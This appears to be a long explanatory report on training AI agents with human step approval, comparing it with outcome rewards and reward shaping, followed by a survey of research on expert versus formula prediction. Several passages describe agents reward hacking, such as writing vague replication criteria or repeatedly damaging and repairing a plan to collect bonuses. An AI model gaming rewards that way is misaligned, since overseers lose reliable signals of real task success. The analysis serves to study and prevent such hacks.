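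For a task that succeeds half the time, s is 0.5. An approver who is always 0.1 too high has a squared error of 0.01, and matching that takes 25 rollouts. If the bias is 0.05, it takes 100. Software agents can often run a task 25 times in an afternoon, but 25 nutrition studies with replications would be a large research programme. Rollouts also give reward to hacks that succeed, as the loan experiment showed.

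The approver's judgment can have an even larger advantage over rollouts when the choice is between two plans. An approver who overrates both plans by 0.1 still gets the gap between them right, and no number of rollouts will estimate it better. If the approver overrates only one plan by 0.1, the gap is wrong by 0.1, and it takes 50 rollouts of each plan to match that accuracy, because the noise in both averages affects the difference.

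Real approvers also make random errors. A scientist may be tired or have just read an unusually good plan. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the squared error of one score is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and five rollouts are enough to match it. The average of four independent scores has a squared error of 0.02, which makes it more accurate than 12 rollouts but less accurate than 13.

Training itself averages out much of the random error in step judgments, because an agent that drafts thousands of similar plans receives thousands of scores, and their random errors largely cancel. Training preserves any bias that shifts the scores in the same direction every time. Using several judges reduces only the errors they don't share.

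The step that raises the chance of success from 30% to 32% takes about 4,300 runs of each kind to detect from outcomes alone. An approver whose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 could provide the same confidence with about 800 scores of each kind, if the scores are right on average. But if the approver is biased by 0.03 in favour of the worse action, more scores only make the agent more certain to choose it. The approver's advantage therefore depends on the bias being smaller than the differences that matter, which are often small when the steps are small.

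### Adding scores without replacing the outcome

So far, the approver's scores have replaced the later rewards. Developers can also add scores while keeping those rewards, which is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do this without changing which behaviour is optimal. They assign each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

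F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without a discount, the agent receives the change in potential at each step. These changes add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If the final potential is always 0, the total reward shifts by the same amount for every run from the same starting point, so the best behaviour doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make worse behaviour optimal, unless developers know more about the task. For example, suppose an agent gets a bonus whenever it improves a study plan but no penalty for making it worse. It can collect unlimited bonuses by repeatedly damaging and repairing the plan. A potential removes this incentive because the agent loses exactly as much reward for the damage as it gains for the repair.

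The same protection applies to reward hacks. Suppose the scientist recognises vague replication criteria as a bad sign and scores them at 0.30, compared with 0.60 for strict ones. The plan had a potential of 0.60 before the agent wrote the criteria.

| | Strict criteria | Vague criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping: reward now | 0 | −0.30 |
| Shaping: expected later reward, including changes in potential | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 |
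| Shaping: total | 0 | 0.35 |
| MONA: approval only | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With shaping, the agent gets the penalty back by the end of the task, so vague criteria remain 0.35 better, as they were without the scientist. With MONA, the scientist's opinion determines which criteria earn more reward. A mistaken score can therefore change what the agent learns if it replaces the outcome reward, but it leaves the best behaviour unchanged if it is used for shaping. This means an approver can be much less accurate if the scores only supplement a trustworthy outcome.

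Accurate scores still matter for how fast an agent learns. Cheng and colleagues note that shaping alone doesn't necessarily speed up learning, because the agent still has to work out the long-term effects of its actions. Their method replaces part of the later reward with guessed values early in training, then gradually returns to the real rewards. The guesses reduce noise but add some bias at first, and the agent would eventually regain the incentive to hack as the real rewards return.

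Shaping also explains why it matters whether developers reward the level of a score or the change in it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that advantages measured under any way of continuing, even a poor one, can serve as step rewards in ordinary training without changing the best behaviour. They also constructed a task in which adding up action values instead loses at least a third of the maximum return.

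Suppose the scientist's action values over three steps are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60 for the familiar method of analysis, and 0.20, 0.20 and 1.00 for the new one. The familiar method has the higher sum, 1.80 against 1.40, because it looks promising for longer. If the scientist would normally choose the familiar method, the starting value is 0.60, and the changes in value from step to step add up to 0 for the familiar method and +0.40 for the new one. Ordinary training on these changes can find the new method, but MONA misses it because the new method's first step looks bad.

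### Are steps easier to learn from than outcomes?

Even a perfect approver would help little if an agent could learn just as quickly from final results. Recent theory compares learning from a correct reward at every step with learning from a single correct total at the end.

Jia and colleagues studied learning from a fixed set of recorded runs. They fit a reward to each step so that the step rewards add up to the recorded totals, then train on the fitted rewards. Errors could cancel within a run, with one step 0.3 too high and the next 0.3 too low. But if many runs pass through the same situation, an error in the earlier steps will usually make some of the totals wrong. Jia and colleagues proved that, under this condition, totals are as informative as step rewards, apart from a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps.

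Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more precisely how many runs are needed. When only each run's total reward is known, the number grows with the fourth power of the number of steps. With a reward for each step, the known minimum grows with the third power. Ignoring constants, a 50-step task could therefore need about 50 times as many runs when only totals are available. Ren and Xie also found that comparisons between pairs of runs can work nearly as well as numerical totals, so calibration isn't essential for judging outcomes either.

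These results assume that the recorded runs adequately cover the situations and actions that good behaviour involves. This assumption is weak for language models. Jia and colleagues note that when the situation includes all the text so far, covering the situations amounts to covering entire runs. Few long runs then share a situation, so the argument about cancelling errors is much weaker.

The gap is much larger when a task succeeds only if every step is right. Ren and Xie proved that learning such a task from recorded outcomes can take on the order of 2ᴴ runs, where H is the number of steps. If a task has 50 steps, each with one right and one wrong option, random choices succeed about once in a quadrillion runs, and a failed run gives almost no information about which step went wrong. A research project with many possible fatal errors has some of this structure, although a capable agent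 starts out far better than random.

Letting the agent collect its own experience doesn't always solve the problem. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns efficiently from outcomes under certain conditions. But it also describes tasks of only two steps where an agent that sees only outcomes needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward. The number grows much more slowly if the agent sees a reward for each step.

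All of these comparisons assume correct step labels, so they show how much a perfect labeller could save, not how much a person will. The largest savings also come from tasks where every step must be right, and in those tasks a label records only whether the step is sound, not how much it will help later. None of these theorems covers the systematic errors people may make when judging a step's long-run value.

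## When do experts predict better than formulas, and when worse?

Psychologists have measured such errors for about a century, usually by comparing experts' predictions about people with those of a simple formula. The psychologist Paul Meehl asked which predicts better in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and researchers have published more comparisons since.

### Gathering facts and combining them

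A professional who predicts how a patient will fare first gathers facts, by interviewing, observing and testing, and then combines them into a prediction. Meehl asked only about how the facts are combined. People use clinical judgment when they combine the facts in their heads, whatever their profession, and mechanical prediction when they apply a fixed rule or formula. The formula can include test scores and also impressions, such as a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, as long as someone records them in a usable form.

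In a 1941 study, psychiatrists' everyday impressions were useful for prediction, but psychiatric staff didn't combine them well. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the study's 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many items were psychiatric impressions, some as speculative as a patient's Freudian character type, and the weights came from judgment and earlier studies instead of a statistical fit. The scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the right one of five outcome categories. The staff, predicting at a conference before treatment, got about 45% right, even though staff also rated the outcomes, which probably made their predictions look more accurate.

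Having more facts didn't rescue the experts either. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students after reading test results and an eight-page personal record and then interviewing each student. The competing equation used two numbers, an aptitude score and the student's high-school grades. The counsellors did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men. By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and the formula had done at least as well in all of them. (Meehl had scored one for the clinicians, but a later correction to its statistics made it a tie.)

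A nutrition scientist who scores a study plan also has to notice the plan's strengths and weaknesses and then turn them into a number. The scientist could be excellent at the first job and mediocre at the second.

### What the reviews found

Grove and four colleagues published the best-known review in 2000. They looked for studies in English since the 1920s that compared people's predictions of human behaviour or health with mechanical ones. The predictions included diagnoses, parole violations, success in training and the bankruptcy of firms. The judges ranged from people with no experience to medical specialists.

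The review's inclusion rules were meant to make the comparison fair. Both methods had to make predictions about the same people, so that neither got easier cases and experts could not skip difficult ones. Both also had to use the same information, or one had to use a subset of the other's. In practice, no formula had more information than the expert, and in most studies the expert had more than the formula. The review also required numerical results, which excluded studies that reported only that a difference was not statistically significant.

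The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons. Mechanical prediction was decisively better in 63 studies, the methods were about equal in 65, and the experts were decisively better in eight. A difference counted as decisive if it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. Grove and Meehl's earlier account, which represents each study by its median comparison, gives counts of 64, 64 and eight.

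Experience and training made almost no difference to how experts compared with formulas. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, even though one might expect interviews to show their skill. The eight exceptions, in which experts did better, had no field or profession in common, though the researchers had hoped to find areas where experts excel. Grove and Meehl attribute these exceptions to chance and to the experts' extra information.

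Grove and Meehl also argue that ties should count in favour of the formula, because formulas are usually cheaper. That makes sense for a clinic that already has a formula, but less sense for an approver judging a study plan that no existing formula covers. In that case, a judge who would equal a good formula about half the time is well worth having. The review left out weather, markets and other outcomes that don't concern people's behaviour or health, so its results may not apply to chemistry experiments or computer programs.

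A second review, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), focused on statistical formulas and on predictions of interest to counselling psychologists. In its strictest sample, of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than experts overall. According to Recht's *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), the formula was more accurate in 52% of these comparisons, the two were about equal in 38%, and the expert was more accurate in 10%.

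Selecting people for jobs and courses is closer to an approver's task, because it means choosing among options before seeing how they turn out. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. The last two columns of the table convert the paper's correlations into the chance of picking the better of two random candidates, assuming that scores and outcomes follow bell curves.

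| Outcome | Formula (r) | Expert (r) | Formula picks the better candidate | Expert picks the better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 | 65% | 59% |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 64% | 62% |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 | 60% | 55% |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 | 70% | 66% |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 | 66% | 65% |

The formula's predictions have a correlation with job performance more than 50% higher than the experts' predictions do, although the experts knew the jobs and the organisations and often had more information about the applicants. In a choice between two candidates, the formula would pick the better performer six percentage points more often.

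Some of the formula's advantage may also be an artefact, because a formula fitted to one group of people picks up chance patterns in that group and does worse on the next. When Kuncel and colleagues applied the strictest correction for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse for any. In one small study of 38 students, faculty ratings did much better than the formula, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.54.

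### Doctors do better than the older reviews suggest

In medicine, experts compare better with formulas in more recent reviews. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies that compared statistical rules with doctors' judgment on real patients, with 46 comparisons in all. A diagnostic rule can improve on a doctor by missing fewer cases of a disease or by clearing more patients, which spares them further tests. No rule did both in any comparison. In 36 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases, and in nine of those the rule cleared more patients. In eight others, the rule missed a larger proportion of cases than the doctors did.

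One study in the review covered 7,940 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors classed 68% of them as low risk, and 3.1% of that group had a clot. A standard scoring rule classed 69% as low risk, and 3.2% had one. In another study, a more cautious rule missed 1.3%, compared with the doctors' 3.0%, but it cleared 24% of patients, while the doctors cleared 67%. Sanders and colleagues think most differences between doctors and rules arise because they have different thresholds for suspecting disease, not because one predicts better.

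*Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies of predictions about how patients' illnesses would develop. It scored clinicians and models by the probability that they would assign a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who doesn't. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians, where 0.50 is random guessing.

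| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues | 124 | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The rows define "about equal" differently. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues count any difference that is not statistically significant as a tie, so small studies produce ties almost automatically. They also judged 39 of their 41 studies to be at high risk of bias. Sanders and colleagues were also concerned about bias in their studies, but suspected that it favoured the formulas.

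One likely reason doctors did about as well as the rules is that they had examined the patients, while many experts in the older studies worked from a file. Another is that Sanders and colleagues included only rules tested on different patients from the ones used to build them. A third possibility, relevant to anyone designing an approval process, is that writing down the facts a rule uses made the doctors' judgment more disciplined. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the study had a structured procedure for collecting data, so doctors may have recorded those facts before giving their own opinion.

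Colunga-Lozano and colleagues found that in all four studies that compared calibration, the models' probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than the clinicians' did. Calibration matters a great deal to a patient deciding whether to accept a 20% risk, but it matters less for training a short-sighted agent, as long as the approver ranks the available actions correctly. However, these doctors were ranking patients, not treatments for the same patient.

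### Why a formula has the advantage

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition, given the way researchers set up the contest. The argument needs only a little algebra.

Suppose a research institute records two facts about each study plan, its size and whether the team has run a similar study before. Take all the plans for small studies by inexperienced teams, and let q be the share of them that succeed. If a judge gives each of these plans the same predicted chance p, the average squared error is

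q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is error from luck, which nobody can remove with only these two facts. The second is zero when p equals q, so the best prediction is the group's success rate. If q is 0.20, that leaves an error of 0.16. Suppose an expert gives half of these plans 0.10 and the other half 0.30, for reasons unrelated to success. The predictions still average 0.20, but the error rises to 0.17. Anyone who departs from the group's rate needs a good reason, because departing for bad reasons raises the error over many cases.

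The formula has to estimate q from past cases, so it does well only if there are enough of those cases and future cases resemble them. Recht adds that the list of possible outcomes must be short, someone must put the facts into machine-readable form, and the average result must be all that matters. Meehl accepted these limits and thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

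Several of the conditions are hard to meet for a research agent. Grove and Meehl point out that ten yes-or-no facts divide cases into 1,024 groups, and a study plan contains far more than ten relevant facts. A formula that adds up points for each fact needs much less data than one that counts successes in every group, but it still needs some outcomes or a sensible guess at the weights.

Formulas can also become outdated. Recht cites medical risk assessments that lose their accuracy within years but stay unchanged for decades. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about this in hiring, where they know of no evidence that changes in jobs have given human judges the advantage. But the problem is inherent in training an agent, because its ability to carry out a plan changes from week to week. For example, the agent may now be able to recruit participants when it could not last month. A human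 approver who knows about the improvement could allow for it immediately, whereas a value model learned from last month's records would need new results first.

### Broken legs

In Meehl's example of knowledge that a formula lacks, a sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to a film on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would rightly drop the equation's prediction. Each kind of accident is uncommon, but there are many kinds, and together they may affect a good share of cases.

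Clinicians often cite such cases in defence of their judgment. Grove and Meehl reply by considering the cases where clinician and formula disagree. Suppose each makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and they agree on 80. They have the same success rate on those 80, so any difference in their overall accuracy comes from the other 20. If the clinician were right in 12 of the 20, the formula would be right in eight, and the clinician would have four more correct predictions. But clinicians are rarely more accurate than formulas overall, so when they depart from the formula, they must usually be right no more than about half the time.

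The broken leg differs from the usual case of an expert overriding a formula because both the injury and its effect are almost certain. Anyone can see the cast, and a person in a hip cast almost certainly won't go to the cinema. A parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner can't be sure that the change is real or how it would affect reoffending.

Clinicians could still improve on a formula by overriding it only in certain cases. Suppose five of the 20 disagreements involve a real broken leg, and the clinician gets four of them right. The other 15 arise because the clinician weighs the ordinary facts inconsistently, and the clinician gets only five of those right. Overall, the clinician is right in nine cases and the formula in 11. Forbidding all overrides would therefore gain two correct predictions, but allowing only the broken-leg overrides would gain five. Grove and Meehl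 acknowledge this possibility and suggest that clinicians should override a formula only when they have a very clear reason. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this rule.

The nutrition agent might plan to recruit 400 participants from a clinic that closed last month. The closure is a broken leg, and an approver who knows about it should give the plan a very low score, whatever the usual success rate of large studies. A feeling that the plan is too ambitious is a much weaker reason to depart from that rate, because the approver may be giving study size the wrong weight.

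### What experts need in order to learn

Psychologists who study experts at work have often been impressed by them. One of these psychologists, Gary Klein, had studied firefighters who made good decisions within seconds, while Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition failed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two tried to work out when each was right, and found that they mostly agreed.

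They name two conditions for skilled intuition. The surroundings must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that indicate what will happen, and people must have enough opportunity to learn those cues through practice and feedback. The cues need not be certain. Poker involves a lot of luck, but good players still learn to recognise a favourable bet. Experts also don't need to be able to name the cues they use. Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

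Either condition can fail. Kahneman and Klein doubt that public information contains cues to how well a share will do, because its price would already reflect them. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose study of long-term political forecasts found experts no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. They think history on that scale is too complex for anyone to predict. In other fields the cues exist, but experts rarely get to learn them. A fire captain with decades of experience may never have seen a fire in a skyscraper whose structural supports have damaged heat shielding.

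People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his suspicions but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

In a review, the psychologist James Shanteau listed livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts as professions with expertise, and stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists and personnel selectors as professions without it. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill within a profession fractionated expertise, and think it is the norm. For example, auditors may be good at assessing accounts receivable but worse at spotting signs of fraud.

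An approver for a software agent may meet both conditions. Programs behave regularly, and a programmer who predicts that a change will break something can often find out the same day. The nutrition scientist gets less feedback, because a replication takes a year and a scientist sees few of them in a career. The scientist's expertise may also be fractionated. Someone who has watched hundreds of studies lose participants might judge recruitment plans well but have no real skill at judging which hypotheses are true.

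Knowing the theory doesn't guarantee good intuition either. In 1969, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked expert methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various psychological experiments. The experts knew the relevant rules but relied on intuition and chose badly. Tversky and Kahneman recommended that researchers calculate the sample size instead.

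Experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, because people can't reliably tell a skilled intuition from a guess that feels right. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he understood each one. Statistics from the training school indicated that the assessments had almost no validity, but he still felt that he understood the candidates. Developers deciding which approvers to trust would therefore do better to look at the regularity of the task and the approver's record than to ask how sure the approver feels.

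### When people overrule an algorithm

Many professionals now see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide and can overrule it. If they know about unusual facts that the algorithm doesn't account for, and use that knowledge well, their overrides should improve the results.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with bail decisions in a large US city. When deciding whether to release defendants before trial, judges may by law consider only the risk of misconduct, such as missing a court date or committing a new crime. An algorithm gives each defendant a risk score and recommends release or detention. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

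It is hard to compare how often released defendants would misbehave under the judges and under the algorithm, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision that researchers want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they see. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, researchers can't tell directly from the data which decision was right.

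Angelova and colleagues get around this by using the fact that the court assigns cases to judges almost at random. The method has three steps:

1. They take all defendants at or below a certain risk score. Suppose 12% of those released by a judge who frees 70% of this group commit misconduct, and the figure is 14% for a judge who frees 90%. Extending the line to a judge who frees everyone gives an estimate of 15% for the whole group.
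2. They repeat this for many different risk scores, which shows how much misconduct would occur if the algorithm released everyone up to each score.
3. They compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. This way, a judge who is simply more lenient doesn't look less skilled.

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These results depend on extending the line correctly, but they were similar when the researchers extended it in other ways or defined misconduct differently.

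The better and weaker judges had similar experience, politics and backgrounds, except that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

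Angelova and colleagues compare this with research on a large forecasting tournament funded by the US government, where the best forecasters were unusually good at separating signal from noise. Interventions improved the forecasts mainly by reducing noise, and much less by adding information or reducing bias.

Angelova and colleagues report mixed results from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendation ended up with worse employees. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, which may reflect greater knowledge. Radiologists given an algorithm's predictions were, on average, no more likely to decide correctly unless they also had contextual information.

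*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes evidence that adding a bail recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. If an AI assistant helps an approver, a recommendation to give a high score might therefore influence the approver more than the underlying analysis justifies.

### Selective labels in training

The same problem arises when developers check an approver's record. Suppose an approver approves 60 of 100 study plans and 30 of them succeed. The approver's success rate is 50%, but nobody knows whether the other 40 would have succeeded. If all 40 would have failed, the success rate for the full set is 30% and the approver chose very well. If all 40 would have succeeded, it is 70% and the approver did worse than choosing at random. The approver also can't learn from the 40 rejections, so Kahneman and Klein's second condition fails for the plans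 the approver judged most negatively.

A value model trained on the 60 completed studies has the same gap. It might learn that plans without a control group usually work, because the approver let them through only when something else made them exceptionally strong.

Foresight approval can avoid this at first. If the approver only scores steps and doesn't block any, every run continues to the end and developers can compare low scores with actual results. But the agent gradually stops taking the steps that the approver dislikes, so developers stop getting new evidence about them. To keep getting it, they would have to run a random sample of low-rated steps from time to time, where this is safe and affordable.

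### An AI that chooses its own questions

Meehl's formulas could only combine facts that people had collected. Current AI systems can read ordinary text and choose which facts to look for, so they now compete with experts at gathering information as well as combining it.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, that directly compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

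These gaps are far larger than the ones between doctors and the old scoring rules. The task is also closer to an approver's, since ordering a test is a step whose usefulness depends on a result the physician hasn't seen yet. The comparison puts physicians at some disadvantage, because a simulated case has no patient to examine and the hardest cases fall outside most generalists' experience. But these disadvantages can't easily explain a gap of 33 points on typical emergencies.

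Diagnosis also suits a learning system unusually well because many past cases, unlike a nutrition study that nobody has repeated, have a known correct answer. But where there are plenty of outcomes to learn from, an AI approver that predicts the measured reward very well could bring back reward hacking, as Farquhar and colleagues' prediction market would.

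## Why do crude formulas beat the experts who supply their inputs?

Experts tend to do worse than formulas that nobody has fitted to any outcome, even when the experts chose the facts that go into the formula. A formula fitted to past outcomes has an obvious advantage over an expert who has seen few of them, but an unfitted formula lacks that advantage. The psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed the evidence and tried to explain the result in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

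A linear model multiplies each fact about a case, called a cue, by a weight and adds up the results. A proper linear model uses the weights that best predict the outcome in a set of past cases. An improper one uses weights chosen some other way, such as by intuition, by a random number generator or by making them all equal. Researchers first standardise the cues, rescaling each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test with scores up to 800 doesn't outweigh a grade average that only goes up to 4 just because its numbers are larger.

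### The Oregon admissions committee

In the spring of 1969, psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 of their graduate students on a five-point scale, from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". Dawes tried to predict the ratings using the standard admissions test score, undergraduate grades and selectivity of the undergraduate college from each student's application.

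With fitted weights, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty's ratings of students not used in the fitting. With equal weights, the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee had more information than either formula, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's. If scores and ratings follow bell curves, equal weights would pick the better of two random students 66% of the time, fitted weights 62% and the committee 56%.

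The committee's correlation comes from only 23 students, because its rating scale changed slightly from year to year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, so we can't conclude from this case alone that the committee did worse than the equal weights. The sample also contained only students the committee had admitted, whose ratings would have varied less than those of all applicants, and this lowers the committee's correlation. Selection affects the formula too, but probably less, because the committee didn't choose students by the formula's score.

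### Five sets of predictions

Dawes and Corrigan had found similar results when they compared judges with several kinds of formula on five sets of predictions. One formula was a model of the judge, which researchers fit to an expert's own judgments and then use in the expert's place. The table gives each method's correlation with the true outcome.

| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
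|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the psychiatric study, 29 clinical psychologists predicted the diagnoses of 861 patients from 11 personality-test scores. The two rows for grades come from two groups of graduate students who judged the same 90 people from ten cues, so the rows are not independent tests. In the last study, laboratory participants estimated the values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses based on size, shape and greyness.

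Equal weights did better than the judges in every row. They also did better than fitted weights on new cases in three of the four rows that allow the comparison. The exception is the psychiatric study, which had by far the most data, with 78 patients per cue. According to Dawes, fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per cue before they do better than equal weights on new cases. The grades study had nine students per cue, and the Oregon study had about 18, since the researchers fitted three weights to half of the 111 students.

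The random weights tested Dawes's own theory. In 1971, Dawes had argued that judges follow sound principles but apply them inconsistently. A model of the judge keeps the principles and removes the inconsistency. If that were the main reason for the model's success, weights taken from experts should do better than random weights.

An assistant generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each data set, with only the direction of each cue fixed in advance. On average, the random weights did better than the experts' weights in three of the five rows. Dawes (1972) wrote "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. The experts had contributed the cues and their directions, but their views on how much each cue mattered added little.

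### What the pathologists saw

A 1972 study by the psychologist Einhorn separates these two contributions. The patients had Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, at a time when it was untreatable and fatal. Pathologists examined each patient's biopsy slide, rated nine features they considered relevant, and then rated the overall severity of the disease (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*).

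All 193 patients had died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long they had lived. The overall severity ratings barely correlated with survival time, and some correlated slightly in the wrong direction. But a formula fitted to the nine features did predict survival, though only modestly. The pathologists had noticed useful signs on the slides but lost that information when they combined the signs into an overall rating.

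Einhorn's formula needed outcomes to find its weights. A model fitted to the pathologists' overall ratings would not have helped, because those ratings contained almost no useful information. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists a change in validity of −0.01 from replacing these pathologists with models of themselves.

### Why adding up works

Simple algebra shows how a sum can predict better than any of its parts. Suppose M standardised cues have an average correlation of r with a standardised outcome and an average correlation of c with each other.

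1. The covariance between the sum and the outcome is the total of the individual correlations, Mr.
2. The variance of the sum is M, one for each cue, plus M(M − 1)c for the overlap between cues.
3. The validity of the sum is its covariance with the outcome divided by its standard deviation:

Mr / √(M + M(M − 1)c)

Suppose a scientist rates nutrition studies on their size, their control group and their recruitment plan. If each rating has a validity of 0.3 and any two correlate at 0.2, their sum has a validity of 0.9/√4.2 = 0.44. The ratings' errors are partly separate and tend to cancel, while their information about success adds up. The sum of ten such ratings would have a validity of 0.57, but ten copies of one rating would stay at 0.3 because they share all their errors.

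When a physician asked whether such a formula could predict how well he and his wife got along, Dawes proposed the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. Among 27 people who kept records, this difference correlated at 0.40 with how happy they said their relationship was. Neither rate was a statistically significant predictor on its own.

### The flat maximum

Equal weights are rarely the best, but the best weights are often only slightly better. Suppose the three ratings have validities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.3 each, and still correlate at 0.2 with one another. The best formula then gives study size almost four times the weight of the recruitment plan.

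| Weights for size, control group and recruitment | Validity |
|---|---|
| Best possible: 0.34, 0.21, 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Equal | 0.44 |
| Best weights in reverse order: 0.09, 0.21, 0.34 | 0.36 |

Dawes calls this a flat maximum, because a graph of validity against the weights is nearly level around its highest point. Even the reversed weights do better than the average single cue. Fitting the weights can therefore raise validity by only 0.03 here, and with a small sample, errors in the fitted weights can easily lower it by more than that. Equal weights avoid this loss because they require no estimation from the data.

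In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) tried to estimate the loss in general. Wainer assumed k uncorrelated cues whose true weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and gave each a weight of 0.5. The paper puts the expected loss at less than k/96 of the outcome's variance, but this is a miscalculation, and the correct figure is k/48. With three cues, the true weights would explain about 81% of the variance, and equal weights would lose about 6 percentage points of that. The argument still holds after the correction, although few real outcomes are that predictable.

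### When equal weights fail

These formulas depend on each cue having the right sign. In the example with three equally valid ratings, giving one the wrong sign reduces the validity of the sum from 0.44 to 0.19. Wainer advises leaving out any cue whose direction is unclear. Some cues need recoding before they are added. For example, a nutrition study can be too short or too long, so the scientist should rate how close it comes to a suitable length.

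The direction must also stay the same whatever the other cues are, which still allows some interactions. In the ellipse study, the experimenters calculated the values entirely from products of the three dimensions, and a simple sum still reached 0.97 because increasing any dimension always raised the value. But a strict diet could make short studies more precise and make participants drop out of long ones. If the two effects are equally large and half the studies are short, strictness has no overall correlation with success, and no weight can make it useful unless the formula also includes a cue for the combination.

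Dawes gave two reasons why sums still work well when measurements are poor. Errors in measuring the outcome reduce all the best weights in the same proportion, so their relative sizes don't change. Errors in measuring the cues blur sharp thresholds into gradual slopes, which a sum can approximate more closely.

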